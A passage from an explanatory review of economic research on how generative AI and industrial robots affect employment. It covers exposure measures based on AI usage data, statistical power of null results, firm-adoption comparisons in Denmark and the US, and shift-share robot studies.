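|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Per job, computing occupations produce about twelve times as many consumer conversations with Claude as office occupations. Some clerical jobs still rank near the top of Massenkoff and McCrory's list. Customer service representatives come second, largely because businesses send their tasks to Claude through automated systems, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. An office clerk whose employer has not bought an AI tool may score low even though AI could do most of the work. A clerk whose job has already gone to another program may also score low, because that work no longer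 produces conversations with Claude. A usage score is therefore a better measure of where people work with AI than of where AI has replaced them.

### Changing only the AI platform

Yin and Ogut also tested how much the choice of platform affects employment estimates. They used 13.1 million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed in exposed occupations after 2022. They repeated the estimate with ten versions of the exposure score, based on several releases of Claude data, Claude's consumer and business channels, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

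Before correcting for who uses each platform, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with employment 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points lower, depending on the version of the exposure measure. The smallest and largest estimates both use consumer Claude conversations. The smallest uses the first data release, from December 2024, and the largest, 1.9 times as big, uses the February 2026 release. Between those releases, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

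Consumer and business data from the same company can produce estimates with opposite signs. When Yin and Ogut used Massenkoff and McCrory's method, the consumer data showed employment losses of 0.08 to 0.10 points and the business data showed gains of 0.02 to 0.06 points. But none of the gains is statistically significant, and both datasets showed losses when the researchers used simple conversation shares instead. Part of the spread may also come from differences in the sample, which ranged from 8.6 million to 12.3 million people because some scores don't cover every occupation.

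The results for earlier years are a more serious problem. For six of the ten scores, exposed occupations were already on a different path from less exposed ones between 2015 and 2021. A separate check on seven versions found no significant pre-trend, so the evidence is mixed, but a researcher who tried only one score could easily have picked one with this problem.

Yin and Ogut correct each score so that occupations count according to their share of jobs rather than their share of conversations. This cut the estimate from the Anthropic-based score by 93 percent and the Copilot estimate by 42 percent. But the correction also raises an occupation's score because it employs many people. Office clerks climbed 132 places, and cashiers joined the most exposed occupations. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that applying the same correction to a plain conversation share turns it into a measure of how many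 people work in the occupation. The correction shows that the original estimates depend heavily on how occupations are weighted, but the corrected estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

### What a null result rules out

Yin and Ogut's estimates are all fractions of a percentage point, and the household survey is much smaller than the one they used. A study using the household survey may therefore miss a real difference and report a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large a job loss could go undetected within the margins of error.

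Meng and Chen start with a survey of how much time people spend with generative AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used it for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour of work with AI therefore saves roughly 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.35 percent for each 1 percent of work time that people spend with AI. Meng and Chen call this full conversion. In a country with 160 million jobs, it would eliminate 2.2 to 3.5 million. This is an extreme case, because workers can use the time they save to get more done.

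The upper bound is the largest job loss, for each 1 percent of work time spent with AI, consistent with the employment data. Meng and Chen rebuilt the Budget Lab's comparison from the household survey for early 2022 to early 2026 and got a bound of 0.39. Full conversion, in which employers turn all the saved time into job cuts, would produce a loss of 0.36 over the same dates. That is below the bound, so the survey cannot rule it out.

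Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 1.3 percent relative to the comparison group, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.0 percent to a rise of 7.6 percent. The share of work time spent using AI is about 13 percentage points higher in the exposed group, a figure derived from the published numbers. Full conversion would therefore reduce the group's relative employment by about 13 × 0.36 = 4.7 percent, just inside the interval.

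In symbols, Meng and Chen assume that

change in log *L*ₒ = −*q* × *D* × *u*ₒ

where *L*ₒ is employment in occupation *o* and *u*ₒ is its exposure score, taken from Massenkoff and McCrory. *D* converts the score into a share of work time and is 0.46 for this comparison. The job loss for each unit of AI time is *q*, so full conversion means *q* = 0.36, and the survey allows any value up to 0.39.

The calculation assumes that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that the people in the time-use survey resemble those in the household survey. It also assumes that no other factor related to exposure changed employment and that AI did not affect the comparison group.

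The most doubtful assumption is that time spent with AI rises in proportion to the exposure score. If it rose 10 percent more steeply, the survey would rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen themselves estimate, from 22 broad occupation groups, that it rises only about a quarter as steeply as assumed. That estimate is rough and doesn't establish how individual occupations compare, but if the true relationship is that flat, the survey rules out much less than the 0.39 figure implies.

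The margin is also thin. When Meng and Chen removed earlier trends from the Budget Lab comparison, the bound ranged from 0.37 to 0.39. One of these versions ruled out full conversion with 499 random simulations but not with nearly two million. They also chose several details of the analysis after seeing the results. Their version of Chandar's comparison, which ends in early 2025, has a wider margin, with a bound of 0.45 against 0.35 for full conversion.

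The null results are therefore compatible with most of the estimates that seem to contradict them, and also with no loss at all. The Burning Glass Institute's 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs and Goldman Sachs's net loss of 11,000 to 16,000 jobs a month are both smaller than the loss expected if all the time AI saves were converted into job cuts. If the assumptions hold, the surveys do exclude a relative loss much larger than the time AI saves.

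Unemployment rates are even less sensitive to job losses than employment is, because most people don't stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen calculate that about 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, because they either find a job or stop looking. Suppose AI eliminates 50 of 1,000 exposed jobs, spread evenly over 39 months, and everyone affected becomes unemployed. At any one time, only about three of the 50 would be looking for work, so the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 points. Massenkoff and McCrory could detect a rise of about 1 point, so they would miss this loss of 5 percent of the exposed jobs.

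### Whom the data cover and when they end

The studies also stop at different dates, during a period when AI use was growing quickly:

| Study | Records | Last period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Makridis and Johnston | Employers' quarterly records | 2024 |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Household survey | Early 2025 |
| Chandar | Household survey | Early 2025 |
| Atkinson and Yamco | Household survey | September 2025 |
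| Massenkoff and McCrory | Household survey | Early 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | ADP payrolls | June 2026 |

Eckhardt and Goldschlag published their study in August 2025, when about 9 percent of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. They found that the most exposed workers were doing relatively well, which is good evidence about the early years of generative AI but not about 2026.

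The household survey covers a wider range of workers than the ADP study, but far fewer young people. The Dallas Fed study divided a sample of about 100,000 people by age and exposure, so it used 12-month averages to reduce the noise. By following people into and out of work, it found that the decline came from fewer new entrants.

The survey also records unemployed people under their last job, not the job they want. A computer science graduate who waited tables in college and cannot find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter. AI could therefore keep graduates out of programming without raising the recorded unemployment rate for programmers. People who have never worked have no recorded occupation, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag put them at less than 1 percent of workers aged 22 to 27. Atkinson and Yamco avoided the problem by not sorting the unemployed by exposure.

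*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, measures AI exposure by college major instead of occupation. A graduate's major doesn't change when a job search fails, so this method includes people who never got the job they trained for, whom studies based on occupation can miss. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

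### Which disagreements are real

The null results for the whole workforce are consistent with the losses among young people. Atkinson and Yamco found both in one survey, and the ADP researchers found both in one set of payrolls. Young people make up less than a tenth of the labor force, so a drop of a few percent in their employment barely changes the total.

Makridis and Johnston counted everyone in an industry, including people at new firms, so the gains they found are also compatible with losses in exposed occupations. Suppose an industry in one state has 300 workers in exposed occupations and 700 in others. If the exposed occupations lose 20 jobs and the others gain 59, employment in the industry grows by 3.9 percent. A study by occupation would show exposed jobs down 7 percent and the others up 8 percent. Both results would be right, but neither would show how many of the 59 new jobs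 were due to AI.

AI can also eliminate jobs outside the exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI takes on a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, which frees that worker to do a low-skilled colleague's work, and the firm cuts the colleague's job. Although AI caused the job loss, a comparison by exposure would show the exposed worker doing better than the others.

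The evidence on recent graduates is harder to reconcile. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the household survey through August 2026 and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change that result. But the Census Bureau's researchers found a clear drop in employment. Some of the difference comes from which graduates they studied. If the most exposed fifth of graduates lost 5 points of employment and the rest lost nothing, the average for all graduates would fall by only 1 point, which the household survey could easily miss. Unemployment also leaves out graduates who gave up looking or went back to school, although Fairlie and Wu's wider measure includes those who still wanted a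 job.

Kaymak and the Budget Lab do disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, and the household survey may not be precise enough to settle the question. Meng and Chen repeated Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison and found that unemployment rose by 0.21 points more among exposed workers than among unexposed workers between November 2022 and January 2026, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. The same calculation for November 2015 to January 2019, before generative AI was in use, gave 0.31 points. Because a gap of that size can open without AI, a rise since 2022 is weak evidence of an AI effect unless it is clearly larger than earlier ones.

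## Firms that adopt AI compared with firms that do not

An exposure score is the same for every accountant in the country, whether their employer uses AI in every audit or blocks it on office computers. Adoption data show which employers and workers use AI, based on surveys, payments to AI companies, and the skills on employees' résumés. Researchers can use these data to compare firms that employ the same kinds of people and check whether jobs disappeared where AI was in use.

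Suppose the number of junior accountants in a country falls by 10 percent. If it fell by 15 percent at firms that use AI and by 5 percent at the others, AI is a plausible cause. If it fell by 10 percent at both, the firms' own use of AI probably isn't the cause. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) made this comparison in Denmark. It found the same kind of decline among young workers in exposed occupations as in the American payroll records, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for it.

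Comparisons of adopters with other firms can still go wrong in four ways. Firms choose whether to adopt, and many are recorded in the wrong group. Some firms change their hiring before they adopt, and adoption at one firm can change employment at another.

### Adopters were different before they adopted

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) studied 21,559 American firms in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, using records from Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments, and Revelio Labs, which compiles job histories from online profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had paid AI companies at least $100 a month for three months in a row. The table describes adopters in the month before they adopted AI and the other firms in December 2024.

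| | Never adopted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 5,633 |
| Median headcount | 27 | 47 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Engineers as a share of staff | 18.6% | 26.8% |
| Entry-level workers as a share of staff | 50.4% | 42.1% |
| Backed by venture capital | 9.5% | 34.0% |

If a typical firm in each group kept growing at its old rate for two more years, the adopter would end up about 9 percent larger relative to the non-adopter, even if AI had no effect.

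Large companies show the same pattern. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational firms after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available to businesses in January 2023. Early adopters had already been hiring more people each month than other firms, and they had more technical staff and a smaller share of junior workers. Hiring also slowed at firms that never bought Copilot, whose monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024. Anyone who looked only at adopters before and after they bought Copilot would have attributed this general slowdown to AI.

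Researchers can compare each firm's growth with its own earlier growth, or with that of firms that adopt AI later and so probably resemble it. Neither method helps if something else affects the firm's hiring when it adopts AI. For example, a start-up that raises $10 million may hire engineers and subscribe to AI tools in the same month, and its growth will then look like an effect of the tools. Studying firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans is more convincing, but such cases are rare.

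### Who counts as an adopter, and since when

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI differ by a factor of about four. Kharazian and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey that found 17 to 20 percent of firms using it between December 2025 and May 2026, and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives that found about 78 percent in November 2025. Part of the difference comes from whether firms are weighted by employment. In the Census survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

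Firms and their workers can also give different answers about whether they use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it, and firms that had adopted it without their workers using it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, among workers in exposed occupations whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40 percent had used chatbots at work and about 7 percent used them daily. Payment records miss workers who use free accounts, and can count a firm as an adopter because one employee has a subscription.

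These errors usually shrink the measured effect. Suppose AI reduces employment by 10 percent wherever firms use it, and 40 percent of the firms counted as non-adopters also use it. Employment in the comparison group then falls by 4 percent on average, so the measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

A yes-or-no question about adoption also groups together very different uses of AI. About 66 percent of the firms in Bonney and colleagues' study used AI to assist workers with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting employment. Employment declines were associated with using AI in business functions and with investing in operations around it. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, they found no such association for workers' use of AI on individual tasks.

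The date of adoption also matters because a firm may change its hiring in advance. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce their employment over the next three years, but the survey doesn't show whether any have already acted on that expectation. If some cut hiring before adopting AI, comparing earlier adopters with later ones can make AI appear to create jobs. For example, if a firm that will buy AI in June stops hiring in January, its staff shrinks while it is still in the comparison group, and firms that bought AI earlier seem to be growing by comparison.

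### The Danish central bank's study

Denmark is one of the few countries with the records to deal with several of these problems. Statistics Denmark asks firms about their use of information technology in a survey shared by European Union countries. The EU's statistical office dropped the questions about AI in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so researchers can tell which firms first used AI in 2023. A separate Danish register lists every wage payment by month.

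*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same detailed industry that reported no use. Adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations, so the researchers compared changes in trend rather than headcounts. They extended each firm's headcount trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it.

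Employment at adopters fell further behind its trend than employment at non-adopters did, by about 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. This doesn't mean that adopters cut 11 percent of their staff, as an invented pair of firms shows:

| | Adopter | Non-adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of 2022 | 80 | 80 |
| Earlier growth per year | 5 people | 1 person |
| Staff expected at the end of 2025 | 95 | 83 |
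| Actual staff at the end of 2025 | 82 | 81 |
| Shortfall | 13.7% | 2.4% |

The adopter is about 11 points further below its trend, yet both firms grew, and the adopter grew more.

The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff, which were about 15 percent below trend by late 2025. Larger adopters stayed on trend. Among the small firms, the fastest-growing did about equally well with or without AI, and the difference appeared among those with middling or weak growth.

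The decline in adopters' employment came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell to about 24 percent below trend, and the average age of employees rose. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. If those two figures average out to the overall shortfall of 11 percent, exposed occupations made up a little over a fifth of adopters' jobs and about half of the missing jobs. The decline was largest among young workers with university degrees. Wages did not respond. Large adopters also moved jobs out of exposed occupations, but they added enough jobs in other occupations to keep total employment on trend.

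Monthly records made these results possible. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the kind of data that most adoption studies use, the confidence bands ran from roughly −8 percent to +5 percent. That range includes the 6 percent shortfall after two years, no effect, and a modest gain. Two years of annual accounts provide only two points for estimating a firm's trend, compared with 24 from monthly records.

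Before 2023, adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically. This is only weak reassurance, because the trends were estimated from 2021–22 employment, and a line fitted to a firm's employment will usually lie close to it. It matters more whether those trends would have continued. Many firms grew unusually fast as the pandemic ended, and fast growth rarely lasts. If adopters had more of that temporary growth than non-adopters, they would have fallen further below their extended trends even without AI.

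Bonin and colleagues write that one overall strategy probably determines both a firm's use of AI and its employment, so they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. For example, a small firm whose owner has decided to stop expanding might adopt AI and hire fewer people as parts of the same plan. About half of the adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable. The losses are concentrated in exposed occupations, which makes AI a more likely cause than a general decision to stay small, but a firm that had decided to employ fewer office staff would also show that pattern.

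### Chatbots and earnings in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard studied the same country and found almost no effect. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect early, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists, journalists and teachers. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024, then compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after chatbots arrived.

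Earnings, hours and hourly wages changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among workers who used chatbots every day or said they were much more productive with them.

The comparison of workplaces gave the same result. Employers that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from others in changes to employment or wage bills, in job creation or losses, or in the mix of people they hired, including early-career workers.

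Work did change in ways that earnings records don't show. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other job tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with active chatbot policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent at workplaces without such policies. Users were also more likely to have moved into a different occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers', but they were too few to raise the average.

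### How both Danish results can hold

The two studies measured different things:

| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data | Firms in the official IT survey | Workers and workplaces in 11 exposed occupations |
| What counts as adoption | The firm first reported using AI in 2023 | The worker uses chatbots, or the employer encourages them |
| Comparison group | Firms reporting no AI use | Workers who don't use chatbots, or workplaces that don't encourage them |
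| Main outcome | Number of staff against the firm's earlier trend | Earnings and hours |
| Last records | Late 2025 | December 2024 |

Because these are different outcomes, workers' earnings could hold steady while firms shrank. If a firm with 50 employees doesn't replace three people who leave, the 47 who remain may work the same hours for the same pay. A study of those 47 would find no effect on hours or pay, and it would not include the three people the firm would otherwise have hired.

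This explanation does not apply to the comparison of workplaces, which did include employment and hiring. The central bank study's later end date explains only part of the difference in results. The gap in that study nearly doubled after the second year, but if those two years began in early 2023, it was already about 6 percent when Humlum and Vestergaard's records ended. A difference that large would have been hard for them to miss if both studies had compared the same groups.

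The comparison groups may account for more of it. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces where the employer promoted chatbots with workplaces where it did not, but where about 40 percent of workers had used them anyway. Promotion almost doubled that share, so use differed by about 40 percentage points between the two groups. If AI use by every worker reduced employment by 6 percent, and partial use reduced it in proportion, the comparison would show a difference of only about 2.4 percent. The proportional effect is an assumption, but the example shows how a moderate loss could nearly disappear in such a comparison.

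Firm size could also explain part of the disagreement. The central bank found no gap at larger firms, so a sample with many workers at large firms would show a smaller average effect. Researchers would have to analyze both sets of firms by the same method to tell how much of the disagreement comes from size and how much from the central bank's assumption that earlier trends would have continued.

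### American firms that buy AI

In Kharazian and colleagues' Ramp data on American firms, employment grew by 10 percent among only some of the firms that bought business AI tools. The finding has circulated widely without that qualification, and it appears to contradict the Danish result. SIEPR cites it as evidence that adoption has not reduced employment.

The researchers ranked adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in their first three months. The top third spent an average of $33.67 a month and the other two-thirds spent $2.78. They compared each group with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later do so at a similar intensity. Over the two years after adoption, average headcount at the heavy spenders was 10.2 percent higher than at the later adopters, and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. The light spenders' headcount was 0.6 percent lower, a difference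 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Heavy spenders were mostly small firms, averaging 27 employees, compared with 193 at light spenders. Multiplying these averages by the number of firms in each group gives about 44,000 workers at heavy spenders and 768,000 at light spenders. The 10 percent growth therefore applies to firms that employ about one in twenty of the adopters' workers.

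It is also doubtful that AI caused the extra hiring. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from the comparison group's. A firm with 27 employees spending $33.67 a month on each of them pays about $11,000 a year for AI. Ten percent more staff is nearly three people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. It seems more likely that firms with money to expand bought AI and hired people at the same time, although a cheap tool can improve a product enough to justify that hiring. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp and Simon for Revelio Labs, the companies that supplied the data.

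These firms are close in size to the Danish adopters that fell behind. But a venture-backed American software company may use AI to build more products, while a Danish firm with 30 office workers may use it to handle the same paperwork with fewer people. The fastest-growing Danish adopters did not fall behind non-adopters either.

Studies of résumés and job advertisements more often find that adoption hurts junior workers. SIEPR lists one, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, among several studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs. That study tracks the seniority of staff in American résumé data and identifies adopters from job advertisements that ask for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements capture the use of general tools like chatbots. A firm that gives everyone a chatbot may never advertise for AI skills, and this method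 cannot detect new adopters that have frozen hiring.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) examines firms that adopted AI in 41 countries and separates the productivity gain, which affects demand for all of a firm's workers, from changes in the tasks that each type of worker does. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), the number of senior employees at adopters rose by 6.7 percent over five years and the number of junior employees fell by 3 percent. At those rates, a firm with 60 senior and 40 junior employees would end up with about 64 and 39, so its total headcount would rise from 100 to about 103. If, for example, the productivity gain alone would have added 4 percent to both groups, the changes in tasks would have added almost 3 percent to senior jobs and removed about 7 percent of junior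 ones.

The Federal Reserve's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no reduction in job postings at firms or in industries with more AI adoption. It counted all postings together, so a similar offset could explain the result if firms advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations and more in others.

### Gains and losses inside the same firm

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues measured both sides of that offset. They used American résumés from 2010 to 2023 to identify employees who built or ran AI applications and what those applications did. They then scored how closely each application matched the tasks of occupations at the same firm, so an accountant's score could be high at one company and low at another.

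AI's effect on an occupation depends on how AI is spread across its tasks. In a job with ten equally long tasks, AI could do 30 percent of the work by doing 30 percent of every task or by doing three tasks completely. In the second case, the worker can easily move to the other seven tasks. Hampole and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14 percent, while a one-standard-deviation rise in how unevenly that exposure was spread increased the share by about 8 percent.

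Firms that used more AI also grew faster. If a firm grows from 1,000 to 1,060 employees while analysts fall from 20 to 19 percent of its staff, the number of analysts still rises slightly, from 200 to about 201. In the researchers' calculations, growth of this kind slightly more than made up for the losses in the most exposed occupations. AI could do few of the tasks in jobs such as food preparation, but these jobs still lost some of their share of national employment because their employers seldom used AI and grew more slowly.

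Selection is still a concern, since firms that are already growing may be the ones that hire AI specialists. Hampole and colleagues addressed this by predicting each firm's AI staff from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually recruited from. This increased the estimated effect of AI on firm growth. The method fails if firms that recruit from one another also share other advantages, such as a booming product market. The study's data also end in 2023 and mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as prediction software, so the balance between gains and losses may differ for chatbots and AI agents.

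*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links a U.S. Census Bureau business survey to the wage forms that employers file for tax purposes. Among firms using AI, 83 percent said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 10 percent said it had increased it and 6 percent said it had reduced it. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, wages in the most exposed occupations grew 2 to 3 percent faster than other employees' wages, and exposed workers were no more likely to be laid off. But at adopters that were cutting staff, exposed workers' wage growth was about 6 to 7 percent lower. These firms adopted AI before ChatGPT's effects could have been large.

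### When an adopter grows at a rival's expense

Growth at firms that adopt AI can hide job losses at other firms, an effect economists call business stealing. Suppose two bookkeeping firms each have 100 employees and 1,000 clients, so each employee serves 10 clients. The first firm adopts AI, which raises that number to 12.5, and cuts its prices. It wins 300 clients from the second firm and 75 who used to do their own books. If both firms adjust their staff to match their workload, the first grows to 110 employees and the second shrinks to 70, so their combined employment falls from 200 to 180.

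| | Clients before | Staff before | Clients after | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 1,000 | 100 | 1,375 | 110 |
| Rival | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 70 |
| Both firms | 2,000 | 200 | 2,075 | 180 |

AI eliminated 20 jobs in the industry, but a difference-in-differences comparison estimates that it added 40 at the adopter, because the method subtracts the rival's loss of 30 jobs from the adopter's gain of 10. For the industry to keep all 200 jobs, the adopter would have to attract 325 new clients instead of 75, on top of the 300 it took from its rival.

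The economists Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found in 2020 that French manufacturers that bought robots increased their employment, while their competitors lost jobs and employment in the industry as a whole fell. Raymond and Dillon cite this work as a reason not to treat gains at firms that adopt AI as gains for the whole market.

Spillovers can also exaggerate job losses. If an adopter turns away a graduate and a non-adopter hires her instead, the adopter ends up one job below its trend and the non-adopter one job above. The gap between them grows by two jobs even though total employment is unchanged.

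Industry totals include both adopters' gains and their rivals' losses. Bonin and colleagues found that AI-exposed industries in Denmark had lost employment relative to others. They attributed only about a quarter of the difference to adopters falling behind their industry peers, and the rest to exposed industries having more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Small adopters also employed too few people to change the national total much.

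The one-quarter estimate covers only losses at adopters. AI's true share would be larger if some non-adopters shrank because adopters took their customers, since those losses are counted in the other three-quarters. It would be smaller if the adopters would have slowed down even without AI.

Some of the losses may fall on freelancers, whom a comparison of adopters' payrolls with other firms' would miss. *Payrolls to Prompts* followed companies that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared. More than half of those that paid such marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. Among the companies that had depended on them most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only about 3 cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 30 cents among moderately dependent companies.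 The most dependent companies had also been spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later drop may have been a return to normal.

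## Automation studies that use changes employers did not choose

When firms choose whether to adopt AI, it is hard to know how much of the later change in their headcount they had already planned. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty if something outside the firms' control pushes some of them, but not similar firms, toward a technology. Economists call such a push an instrument if it changes who adopts the technology and affects jobs in no other way.

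Suppose a government offers small firms free AI subscriptions. Two thousand firms apply, and a lottery picks 1,000 winners. Because chance alone separates the winners from the losers, the two groups should have similar plans on average. Two years later 60 percent of the winners use AI, as do 20 percent of the losers, who bought it themselves. The winners' headcount has grown by 1.2 percentage points less than the losers'. The effect of adopting AI is then

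−1.2 / (0.60 − 0.20) = −3 percent

Dividing by 0.40 is necessary because the lottery changed the behavior of only 40 winners in every 100. The estimate applies only to those firms, not to firms that would have bought AI anyway or that turned it down even when it was free.

The calculation fails if the prize affects headcount in any way other than by changing AI use. Winners that would have paid for AI anyway save the cost of the subscription and could spend the money on staff. If winners also get a free management course, the estimate mixes the effect of the course with the effect of AI. No statistical test can rule out every such effect, so an instrument's credibility depends on the explanation of how it works.

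### Predicting robots from a region's old industries

Economists who study industrial robots rarely have a lottery, but robots spread much faster in some industries than in others. A region full of car plants therefore received more of them than a region full of textile mills. A shift-share design uses this difference to predict each region's exposure:

exposure of region *r* = sum over industries *i* of (share of *r*'s earlier jobs in industry *i*) × (growth in robots per 1,000 workers in industry *i* elsewhere)

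The shares come from an earlier date because robots change where people work. The robot growth, or "shift", comes from elsewhere because local events can affect both robots and jobs. If a union wins a large raise, for instance, carmakers may respond by buying robots and cutting staff.

The table works through the formula for two invented regions, North and South.

| Industry | New robots per 1,000 workers abroad | Share of jobs in North | Share of jobs in South | North's exposure | South's exposure |
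|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50 | 10% | 2% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Plastics | 10 | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Textiles | 0 | 5% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The formula predicts four more new robots per 1,000 workers in North than in South, although nobody has counted the robots in either region. A researcher would then check whether employment fell more in North than in South.

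### Robots in American regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied this design to 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. They used each zone's industry mix in 1970 and the growth in the number of robots between 1993 and 2007 in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. The robot counts cover 19 industries and come from a trade body that surveys robot suppliers.

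Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. The standard errors are 0.09 and 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. The employment effect would lower North's share of people with jobs about 1.6 points more than South's.

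The estimate implies that each robot eliminated about six jobs. One robot per 1,000 workers is about 0.6 robots per 1,000 residents, because many residents don't work, and 3.9 lost jobs per 1,000 residents divided by 0.6 robots is about 6.5. This is more than a robot could replace directly, since Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people in the tasks it takes over. Many of the other losses came from lower spending, because people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts buy less from local shops and builders. In a closely related estimate, manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in the share of people with jobs. A study of only factory workers would have missed most of the effect, as would a study of unemployment, since about three-quarters of the additional people without work had left the labor force.

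Two checks support robots as the cause. Between 1970 and 1990, zones that later had high exposure to robots had similar trends in employment and wages to other zones. Industries that added more robots also produced more while employing fewer people, whereas a slump in demand would have reduced both.

The size of the effect is less certain. The employment estimates are about 30 percent smaller without a separate adjustment for the textile, paper and printing industries, which were shrinking for other reasons and used few robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment fell to 0.25 points and the effect on wages rose to 1.13 percent. They suggest that employers may have restored some of the jobs as wages fell in the affected zones.

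### Robots in Germany

The same design produced a different result in Germany, which had far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used social security records for 402 local areas from 1994 to 2014 and found that each additional robot eliminated 1.7 factory jobs and added 2.0 jobs outside manufacturing, so total employment barely changed.

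With standard errors suited to this design, neither the factory losses nor the gains elsewhere are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The estimated net gain of 0.3 jobs per robot has a margin of error that runs from a loss of roughly 1.9 jobs to a gain of 2.5. That range excludes a loss as large as the six jobs per robot estimated for the United States, but it includes a modest loss.

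Almost all the new jobs were in business services, which include cleaning, security and computing firms that work for other companies. Some of these may have been existing jobs that manufacturers moved to contractors. Goldschmidt and Schmieder showed that German companies were outsourcing their own cleaners and guards during the same years. A factory that did this while installing robots would add to both the losses in manufacturing and the gains in services. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have accelerated this outsourcing. If it did, the robots displaced fewer factory workers and created fewer jobs elsewhere than estimated.

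Here too, manufacturing lost jobs mainly because factories hired fewer young people entering the workforce, who found jobs in services instead. People already employed in exposed areas became more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a different occupation.

Before the robots arrived, German areas with high future exposure had been gaining factory jobs faster than other areas, so a decline already under way cannot explain their later losses. If that faster growth would have continued without robots, the estimate understates the losses robots caused.

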